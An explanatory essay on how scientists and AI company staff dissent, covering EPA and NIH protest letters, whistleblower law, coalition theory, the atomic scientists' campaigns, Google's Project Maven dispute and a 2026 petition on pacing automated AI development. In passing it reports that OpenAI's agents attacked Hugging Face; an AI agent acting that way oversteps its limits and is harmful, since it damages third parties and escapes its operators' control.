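In 2025 many American government scientists objected in public. On 9 June staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sent their director the Bethesda Declaration. TRT World's *'We dissent'* reports that 92 signed by name and 250 anonymously. They protested the cancellation of 2,100 research grants worth more than $12 billion. They wrote that ending a $5 million study when it is 80% complete wastes $4 million rather than saving $1 million.

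They modelled their letter on one that the director, Jay Bhattacharya, had helped write in 2020 against Covid lockdowns, which would have made it awkward for him to punish them. He met some of the named signatories in July. Nearly 500 employees eventually signed, but the authors said that he did not address most of their concerns, according to R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026).

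The NIH does not appear to have disciplined the signatories as a group. But it put one of the organisers, Jenna Norton, on leave in November 2025, after she had also criticised the administration during a government shutdown (Michigan Public's *She criticized President Trump during the shutdown* (2025)). It ordered her back to work the following May without giving a reason, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026), which her supporters publish.

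Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fared much worse after their Declaration of Dissent of 30 June accused the agency's leaders of politicising science and abandoning public health protections. Eos' *Dissenting EPA Scientists Placed on Leave* reports that 620 people signed, including more than 300 EPA staff, and that 170 of those staff gave their names. On 3 July the agency put about 140 of them on leave. Its press secretary said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career officials who unlawfully undermined the agenda that Americans had voted for.

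The EPA's own advisers had seen nothing unlawful. Kaeding, of Wisconsin Public Radio, reports that the head of the agency's ethics office wrote on 1 July that staff were "simply exercising their First Amendment rights". On 2 July and again on 28 August, an agency lawyer advised against punishing them. On 29 August the EPA dismissed two of them, biologists at a laboratory in Minnesota.

By early September the agency had suspended about 100 signatories for two weeks without pay, dismissed nine who were on probation and told six others it intended to remove them, according to union figures in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). A letter from 22 senators, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), puts the final number of dismissals at 20, including seven people on probation. By that count, about one in seven of those put on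 leave lost their jobs.

Civil-service protection reduced the risk of dismissal but did not remove it. Most permanent staff received only a suspension or reprimand, but by the senators' count, 13 of the 20 people dismissed were not on probation. Lawyers for the dismissed staff say the EPA singled out probationary employees because they could not appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

Some dismissed employees appealed to the board, arguing partly that the EPA had treated them more harshly than others who signed the same letter (PEER). Fifteen suspended employees complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff (Mehta, 2026, *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*). Seven former employees sued in the summer of 2026, as did a water engineer who had sat on an EPA advisory council (Michigan Public, 2026, *Former EPA adviser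 claims agency violated whistleblower protections after petition criticism*). The EPA employees' union has since accused the agency of cancelling its contract partly to make such discipline easier (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

The Federal Emergency Management Agency also put staff on leave over an open letter. It closed its investigation after eight months and told more than a dozen of them to return, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Reinstates Staff Who Criticized Trump Cuts to Agency* (2026).

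Outsiders know more about the EPA's motives than about OpenAI's reasons for dismissing its three safety researchers, because journalists obtained the ethics office's emails through a freedom of information request. They could not have made such a request to a private company.

### American law for public employees

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it gives federal scientists protection from their employer that staff at OpenAI do not have. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the employer's interest in running its service. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties. A federal toxicologist therefore has a stronger constitutional claim if she signs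 a public warning at home than if she puts the same warning in a memo that her job requires her to write.

The Whistleblower Protection Act may cover the memo, since it protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger as well as reports of illegality. Unlike the laws that protect company staff, it also allows employees to go to the press, as long as the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights, because only an agency regulation, not a statute, forbade the disclosure. By then Congress had extended the Act to reports of censored research, if the censorship would lead to a danger or an abuse that the Act already covered.

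The Act does not protect simple disagreement with a lawful policy. Its enforcement is also less independent than Congress intended. In May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had let immigration judges take a free-speech complaint straight to federal court. The government wanted them to use the system the Merit Systems Protection Board oversees, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Trump in dispute over immigration judges’ speech restrictions* (2026). A month later the court let the president dismiss members of another independent agency at will and declined to hear the case of a board member he had removed (National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026)). A scientist who says the administration punished her may therefore have to complain to officials the president can dismiss.

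The administration also claims that the Constitution lets the president ignore dismissal rules for many officials. The board accepted this argument in March 2026 in a case about two immigration judges, and a federal appeals court was due to hear the case that autumn, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. In October a district judge in New York rejected the argument in another case (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers*).

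Researchers who do classified work have fewer ways to dissent. Suppose Ruth, who assesses dangerous models, leaves her company for a government laboratory and finds that a classified system misidentifies targets. She can tell an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and in some cases Congress, but telling a journalist would be a crime. If she worked for an intelligence agency, the Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover her. She could report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible before it goes to the agency's head and then to Congress. She could use this procedure to report that the system breaks the law, but not to object that the government should never have built it, because the procedure excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

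Intelligence officers also have weaker job security. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that an appeals court ruled for officers whom the CIA wanted to remove over their work on diversity, but accepted that they had no right to keep their jobs. They could only insist that the agency follow its own rules on reassignment and appeal.

### British civil servants

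The Public Interest Disclosure Act covers British civil servants but not the armed forces or the staff of the main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, anyone who works for those agencies commits a crime by disclosing any information about their work without permission, even if it does no harm. Other officials commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not defend himself by arguing that he had acted in the public interest.

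Britain's civil service code requires officials to be honest and impartial, and to carry out ministers' lawful decisions whether or not they agree. Officials who think an instruction breaches the code can complain within their department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. In 2025 more than 300 Foreign Office staff wrote to the foreign secretary to question the government's policy on Gaza. The department's two most senior officials replied that resigning was "an honourable course" for anyone who profoundly disagreed.

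### Disputes at public AI bodies

The longest public dispute has been at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It depends heavily on government money, but it is a charity, so its staff are not civil servants. In March 2024 more than 180 people signed a letter objecting that the institute had appointed four men to senior posts. That December, during a restructuring that threatened many jobs, 93 staff told the trustees that they had no confidence in the executive team.

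In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute that it should focus on defence and national security, and suggested that its leadership might need to change. The institute risked losing funding. A month later a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission that the trustees had failed in their duties and that the institute might collapse. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave.

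The letters, Kyle's intervention and Innes's departure are all documented. Staff complained to the regulator anonymously, and their account of a culture of fear remains an allegation. The institute's chair has said that an outside investigation found no substance in it. It is unclear who forced the change of leadership, because both the staff and the minister were pressing for it. Staff who wanted new leaders but not more military research got only the new leaders.

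The evidence of dissent at the American government's AI institute is thinner. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on catastrophic risk. The government appointed him the next month, and no public resignation over it is known. In March 2025 WIRED published details of new instructions to the institute's outside research partners, which dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". WIRED had seen the instructions, but the researchers who criticised them did so anonymously. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

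Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. No organised staff protest over the change appears to be public. Staff may have agreed with it, or they may have objected privately, as the civil service expects them to.

### What is known about China

Chinese AI researchers can face travel restrictions as well as pressure at work. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had handed over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. A revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, requires people who handled secrets to get approval before going abroad and restricts where they can work for a period after they leave their posts.

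Some Chinese scientists discuss the dangers of AI publicly. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, has signed international statements about catastrophic risk. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a conference organised by the government that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Neither man was opposing an official position, however, since the government also says it worries about AI safety.

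The clearest report of dissent inside a Chinese developer is anonymous. In July 2025 someone claiming to work at Huawei's AI laboratory wrote online that colleagues had copied rival companies' models and presented them as their own. Huawei denied copying. The author said he feared retaliation. Nobody has publicly confirmed who he was or what happened to him.

There appear to be no surveys of Chinese AI researchers' willingness to disagree, and no public record of a group of them opposing a government or company policy on AI. As Kuran's model of hidden opinion implies, the absence of recorded dissent does not show that they agree with those policies.

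## Why coalitions of dissenters divide after they win

Leo Szilard's petition never reached President Truman, but in the autumn of 1945 he joined a much larger group of scientists that defeated a government bill on atomic energy. Within five years, members of that group disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Political scientists who study revolutions have tried to explain why such alliances divide.

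### Negative coalitions

A negative coalition is a group united by what it opposes rather than by what it wants. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Dix used the idea to explain why some Latin American revolutions succeeded and others failed. The successful movements united different classes that all rejected the government, often because it had alienated each of them in a different way. Beissinger notes in *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (2013) that this cannot be the full explanation, because many governments behave outrageously without producing such an alliance.

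Beissinger tested the idea on Ukraine's Orange Revolution. In November 2004 the authorities falsified a presidential election to favour Viktor Yanukovych, the candidate backed by the outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma. Up to a million people protested in central Kyiv. The authorities had to repeat the vote, and the opposition's Viktor Yushchenko won.

Beissinger's main evidence was a survey of 1,801 Ukrainian adults in March 2005. He counted as revolutionaries the 18.6% who said they had both protested and voted for Yushchenko in the repeat election. Since people might exaggerate their part in a successful revolution, he compared this result with a survey of 2,044 adults taken the previous December, before the repeat vote, in which 13.6% were revolutionaries. He estimated that no more than 10–12% of the March sample had misreported what they did.

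| Subject | Views of the revolutionaries in March 2005 |
|---|---|
| Kuchma's record as president | 93% rated it 3 or lower out of 10; 60% gave the lowest possible score |
| A multiparty system | 34% for, 38% against, 28% unsure |
| The economy | 53% for a mixed economy, almost a quarter for central planning, 9% for a free market |
| Foreign policy | 46% for closer ties with the West, 22% with Russia and its neighbours, 33% for neither |

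Beissinger then grouped the revolutionaries by their answers to nine policy questions. He found three groups of about equal size: nationalists who favoured free markets, nationalists who opposed free markets, and socialists. The groups disagreed about most of the main issues in Ukrainian politics, but their average ratings of Kuchma were almost identical, at 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7.

The revolutionaries also had more in common than dislike of Kuchma. 92% called Ukrainian their native language, compared with 31% of those who opposed the revolution without protesting. Beissinger thought this shared identity helped people who wanted different policies join forces quickly.

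When a coalition like this wins, its members have to choose a replacement, and they never agreed on one. Yushchenko dismissed his main ally, Yulia Tymoshenko, as prime minister in September 2005. The revolution's supporters went back to their separate parties, and Yanukovych became prime minister in 2006. Riabchuk writes in *Pluralism by default* that a new pro-western coalition took office after the 2007 election but collapsed after a year.

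Beissinger argues that mobilising quickly makes the problem worse. Organisers who need to fill a city square within days have to accept everyone who comes, while a guerrilla movement that fights for years can choose its recruits and teach them its doctrine. He had no similar surveys of guerrilla movements, so he could not test this comparison the same way.

### Three groups with one objection

Suppose Joan's company asks its 300 researchers to vote on how fast it should develop AI. All of them rank the current policy, building as fast as possible, last. One hundred want a halt, 100 want a slower pace, and 100 would keep the pace but add outside audits. If the company asks whether to end the current policy, all 300 vote yes. If it then asks what should replace that policy, each option gets 100 votes and none has a majority.

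The company could instead put the options to a vote two at a time. If both the halt group and the audit group rank a slower pace second, it beats each other option by 200 votes to 100. But suppose the audit group prefers a short halt to a slowdown lasting years, and the slower-pace group prefers audits to a halt. Then a halt beats a slower pace, a slower pace beats audits, and audits beat a halt, each by 200 to 100. Whichever option the company adopts, 200 people would prefer one of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

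Now add a combined plan, in which the company slows down, admits outside auditors, and halts if a model fails an audit. Suppose every group ranks this second:

| Rank | Halt group | Slower-pace group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halt | Slower pace | Audits only |
| 2 | Combined plan | Combined plan | Combined plan |
| 3 | Slower pace | Audits only | Halt |
| 4 | Audits only | Halt | Slower pace |
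| 5 | Current policy | Current policy | Current policy |

The combined plan now beats every other replacement by 200 to 100, although it is nobody's first choice.

A combined plan may still fail if the groups wait until they have won to agree on it. Suppose each of three groups values its first choice at 10 points, the combined plan at 7, and either of the other groups' first choices at 2. At the start of the campaign, each group thinks it has a one-in-three chance of getting its first choice. Fighting for it is worth (10 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 points, on average, so all three prefer the combined plan.

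Once the old policy is gone, management may hint that it would accept audits alone. The audit group then does better by abandoning the combined plan if it thinks its chance of getting audits alone is above 62.5%, because at that chance the expected value of abandoning the plan is 10 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.375 = 7, the same as the value of the combined plan. The groups should therefore agree on a plan before anyone knows which of them management will favour, and announce it publicly so that any group that later abandons it loses some credibility.

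### Riker's size principle

The political scientist William Riker gave another reason for winning coalitions to lose members. According to his size principle, as summarised in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, people form coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure winning.

Suppose nine people decide by majority vote how to divide $90. If seven of them vote together and share the money equally, each gets about $12.86. But five votes are enough to win, so five of the seven can drop the other two and take $18 each.

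Riker derived the principle by assuming that one side can gain only what the other loses, that members can pay one another for support, and that everyone acts rationally and has perfect information. People who are unsure how others will vote have good reason to keep some spare members, because a coalition of exactly five loses everything if one person defects.

Other political scientists doubted the principle even under these assumptions. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, found a difficulty in Riker's derivation. Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, argued that the proof held only for a very restricted class of games and that votes in the US House of Representatives did not follow the principle.

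If a company slows down, every researcher who wanted this benefits, however many others asked for it too, so dissenters seldom have a fixed prize to divide. An extra member is a disadvantage only if she weakens their demand. In Joan's company, the halt and slower-pace groups have 200 votes together and could drop the audit group to get a stricter plan. But dissenters usually have no formal vote, so they do not know how many supporters they need to persuade management, and dropping a third of their supporters would be risky.

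### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission to control atomic energy. Its supporters argued that only government control could prevent misuse. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, thought the United States needed to be strong because of the state of the world.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb feared that the army would keep control of atomic energy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the bill would have let military officers hold the commission's two most powerful posts in some circumstances. Scientists who revealed atomic information could also have faced years in prison. When the House committee allowed only one day of hearings, Szilard and others went to Washington to demand more, and got a second day.

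These scientists had disagreed about Hiroshima, and they disagreed about the bill too. Garisto's *December 1945* (2021) reports that Szilard had tried to prevent the bombing, while most atomic scientists supported it at first. *The Manhattan Project* notes that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many at Los Alamos were loyal to Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, and on 16 October a scientist there told the Chicago group that his colleagues were still divided. Even so, Garisto reports that scientists at all four of the project's main sites agreed before November to send people to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

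Besides objecting, the scientists campaigned for civilian control, less secrecy and international control of atomic weapons. International control could mean different things. Time magazine reported that Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on the bomb, favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Others could support international control without deciding whether the United States should give up its bombs first.

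Their allies included the League of Women Voters, a large union federation and the Farm Bureau. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that gave civilians control. The scientists had helped his committee understand the physics, and they now had a specific bill to support.

The scientists won civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, but got much less than they wanted on secrecy. The Act put five civilian commissioners in charge of both research and weapons, though the Senate had added a committee to represent the armed forces. The Senate had also strengthened the secrecy rules after a spy scandal that February. Information about atomic weapons was secret unless the commission released it, and anyone who revealed it intending to injure the United States could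 face the death penalty. The National WWII Museum therefore overstates the scientists' success when it writes that they got restrictions on sharing atomic knowledge relaxed.

### The decline of the movement

International control depended on the Soviet Union as well as Congress. The American proposal would have made countries accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and by the end of 1946 the talks had effectively failed. The Nuclear Museum calls the plan's failure a turning point towards the Cold War.

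The scientists' main organisation, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), survived this defeat. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. But some veterans of the campaign were unhappy with the commission they had helped to create. That spring Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained to its chairman that the commission was too reluctant to upset conservative politicians and the armed forces, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*.

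In May 1949 members of Congress attacked the Atomic Energy Commission over missing uranium and a fellowship it had given to a student with communist views. The administrative committee of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) agreed unanimously at an emergency meeting that the situation was serious, and discussed how to defend civilian control of atomic energy. The federation's leaders could still unite against a threat, though the larger campaign had lost much of its momentum.

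In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding (2004) attributes the movement's end partly to political repression and partly to changing ideas about science. Many members had also returned to university research, and the government by then paid for much of it. These pressures would have weakened even a movement whose members agreed on everything, so its decline is only modest evidence for the theory of negative coalitions.

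### The split over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials then wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight opposed the programme.

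They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon. They wrote that its explosive power was limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

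The advisers also had practical objections. Nobody yet knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that trying to build one would divert resources from ordinary atomic bombs, which could already deter the Soviet Union.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb feared that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did. Edward Teller, its most determined advocate, had made a similar argument to Fermi in October 1945, writing that if scientists could develop the weapon, Americans could only delay it by some years. He also thought international control would be more stable if everyone understood the full danger. Teller and Fermi could therefore both hope for international control but disagree about whether the United States should build the bomb.

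The five commissioners were also divided, three against the programme and two in favour. In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that the commission could not settle the question on its own. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

After the Second World War, Harold Urey and Hans Bethe both belonged to a small committee, chaired by Albert Einstein, that raised money for the atomic scientists' movement. In January 1950 Urey said publicly that he had reluctantly concluded that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, because he did not want his country to lose an arms race. In early February Bethe and 11 other physicists asked the government to promise never to use the weapon first.

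Scientists' views on the 1945 bill were a poor guide to their positions on the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer had all accepted the bill, but Lawrence now wanted the hydrogen bomb while Fermi and Oppenheimer opposed it. Urey had opposed the bill but now supported the weapon. We would expect this if the campaigners of 1945 had never settled what America should do without international control.

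But after they won, the scientists united behind a replacement for the May–Johnson bill and helped turn it into law. The simplest version of the theory predicts that they would have divided at once. Their worst split came more than three years later, over a different question and after the Soviet test had changed what was at stake. Even a coalition with a detailed programme might have divided over that question.

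Secrecy also makes the case harder to interpret, because officials and advisers conducted most of the debate in private and FAS could not discuss the full evidence or ask its members to vote on it. The advisers' positions could also be complicated. In 1954 a government lawyer reminded Oppenheimer that he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

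Later evidence did not end the disagreement over who was right. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers' opposition had been basically correct.

### What may keep a coalition together

A shared positive demand helps because members have already agreed on at least part of what should replace the policy they oppose. McMahon's bill gave the atomic scientists something specific to defend after Truman abandoned the first bill. But the demand has to cover the issue that later divides them. The American Association of Scientific Workers, founded in 1938, aimed to apply science to "all problems of human welfare", which its members could all support without agreeing about foreign policy. Garisto writes that the association splintered after the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany and war approached.

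A permanent organisation can also help, because its members keep meeting after the campaign and can work out a position on new questions. Through FAS, scientists responded within days when Congress attacked the commission in 1949. But FAS could not keep veterans of the movement on the same side over the hydrogen bomb. The guerrilla movements Beissinger describes may hold together better, but partly by indoctrinating recruits and removing dissenters, which would defeat the purpose of an organisation that exists to protect dissent.

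Members also need to settle disputes in a way the losers will accept. They could agree to rank the options, as in Joan's company, and let the minority publish its reasons. The General Advisory Committee did something similar in 1949. The eight members at the meeting agreed on a common report, which Oppenheimer signed as chairman. They put their disagreement about the American commitment in two separate statements, each signed by its supporters, so Truman's officials could see that all eight opposed the programme.

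Ukraine's Orange coalition collapsed even though its politicians had elections and a parliament in which to settle their disputes. Tymoshenko's supporters could accept an election result and still stop cooperating with Yushchenko. A coalition can choose a plan by vote, but the losing members will stay only if they expect to get less by leaving.

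## What happened to AI staff coalitions when companies changed position

Staff at AI companies who win a dispute usually get a promise that management can later withdraw, whereas the atomic scientists helped to win a law that only Congress could change. Google's staff won such a promise in 2018, and the company withdrew it in 2025. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies formed a larger coalition, and within a day or so two of their employers said they agreed with it.

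### Google staff against Project Maven

The US defence department set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. The company called this work "non-offensive" and said people would review the images the software flagged.

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

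Bloomberg reported that nine engineers refused to build a security feature Google needed to bid for sensitive government contracts, and that managers postponed it. Other engineers could have built it, but the refusal probably had more influence because thousands of colleagues were objecting to military work at the same time.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. The contract was worth only about $9 million at first, but leaked emails showed that executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

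Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week later. He promised that Google would not build weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. He also said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. His promise was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that staff had asked for.

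The promise affected Google's business for a while. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also admitted it lacked some of the required government certifications.

### How Google's promise ended

Several prominent organisers left within two years. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the opposition to Maven, also helped organise a walkout by about 20,000 employees in November 2018 over Google's handling of sexual harassment. The following April, she and another walkout organiser, Claire Stapleton, said managers had punished them by changing their jobs. Google denied retaliating. Both women had left by the end of July 2019. That November, Google fired four employees who had been active in other protests, accusing them of breaking data-security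 rules, which they disputed.

In March 2019 Google appointed an outside advisory council on AI ethics. More than 2,000 staff signed a petition against one member because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. It does not appear to have created another. The council could only have given advice, but it might have objected publicly when Google later changed its principles.

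Meanwhile Google's military business grew. In December 2022, Google and three other companies won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which added to its work on Project Nimbus. Neither contract clearly broke the principles, because customers use cloud computing for many purposes other than injuring people.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications that it would not pursue, which had been in place for six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the decision by saying that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon 14 months after deleting the list.

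Google staff still objected, but in smaller numbers. Computer Weekly puts opposition to the 2026 agreement at more than 600 employees, about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff, compared with nearly 5% in 2018. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the 2026 letter came mainly from AI researchers and the company had more than doubled in size. The drop still suggests that Google's leaders had less to fear from their staff in 2026.

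The military went on using Maven with other suppliers, and Computer Weekly says the system has reportedly helped select targets in the Iran war. An engineer who opposed the contract to avoid contributing to drone strikes got what she wanted for several years, but one who hoped to prevent the strikes did not.

### The safeguards Google's staff lacked

Google's management wrote the principles, decided what they meant and could repeal them. It did not need the approval of staff or any outside body, and it did not owe staff notice of changes. The campaigners of 2018 had called for a policy that Google would enforce, and they had not secured any outside enforcement.

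Requiring independent approval to weaken Google's principles would have helped more than requiring notice. If Google had promised a year's notice and announced the change in February 2025, the notice period would have ended in February 2026, two months before the Pentagon agreement. Staff would have gained time to organise, but management could have kept to the same timetable. If an independent body had needed to approve the change, management could not have made it alone.

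The DeepMind staff who sought union recognition in 2026 asked Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give them a contractual right to refuse military work. That right would have protected individuals even after Google dropped the original pledge. If Google restored only the pledge, it could delete it again.

Google can reasonably reply that no company should have to follow a policy forever because its staff once demanded it. By 2025, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, AI systems had become more powerful, and most of Google's workforce had joined since 2018. These are good reasons for Google to be able to revise the principles, but they do not explain why the employees who had won those principles should have no part in revising them.

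### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

Employees of several AI companies published the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement warned that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

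The signatories asked only that the US government back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival had slowed down. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown yet, and they asked nothing of their employers.

The number of signatures rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives the total on the first day, and a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from that evening shows where the signatories worked. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a count from the next day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a later total.

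| Date in 2026 | Signatures | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | 867 named and 267 anonymous; 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere |
| 29 July | 1,171, then 1,224 | Two counts on the same day |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, had signed by then |

thezvi also quotes an estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The estimate uses LinkedIn profiles to count each company's employees, so it is rough. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because its signatories include people who work elsewhere in Google. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, according to the three safety researchers the company dismissed that month, or about 3.8% on the same LinkedIn count.

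Many signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist. xAI was the most notable absence.

### How the petition came close to an official position

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition almost immediately. According to thezvi, OpenAI said AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on tools for doing so. Anthropic said its own research also pointed to the need for such tools. Google and Meta do not appear to have made similar public endorsements.

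Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic employees who signed in July were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, since the company had already asked for more than the petition did. In June it had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, Axios reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes his separate proposal to require testing of models by outside experts and to let a government agency block dangerous ones.

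The endorsements nearly made the petition an official position, but neither company attached a budget, a deadline or a new rule to them, so an OpenAI engineer could keep building the next model as before.

When management endorsed a petition, a signature also became weaker evidence that the signer would press for the change against management's wishes. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are committed enough to press for a slower pace even if management opposed it. Without management's support, half of these 100 sign a petition for a slower pace, as do 2% of the other 900. That makes 68 signatures, about 74% of them from committed researchers. If the chief executive signs first, 90 of the committed researchers might sign, along with 20% of the rest. The total rises to 270, but only a third come from committed researchers. The company's leaders then know that the proposal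 is popular, but are less sure how many people would resist if management changed its mind.

The real signatures partly fit this picture. Less than a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, compared with about half of those who signed the February letter on military AI. People had less to fear when their employers agreed with them. But the petition also asked for something milder, which may have made people more willing to give their names.

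The Stanford Review's hostile investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, presents the petition as part of a premeditated campaign. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and some of its members have long worried about AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped the petition's organisers, and The Stanford Review traces links between both groups and the movement's donors. But shared donors and former jobs don't show that anyone misled the signatories, and the article wrongly describes the petition as a call to slow down. Altman's remark is stronger evidence that the petition did not come from staff alone, because it shows that a company the staff might have wanted to influence helped with the wording.

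### What happened after the endorsement

On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models, though not stop training them. He thought that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
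2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei too, but thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

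President Trump rejected a slowdown. He said "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. In China, the state-owned Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The petition's supporters had therefore received little encouragement from the two governments whose cooperation mattered most for its request.

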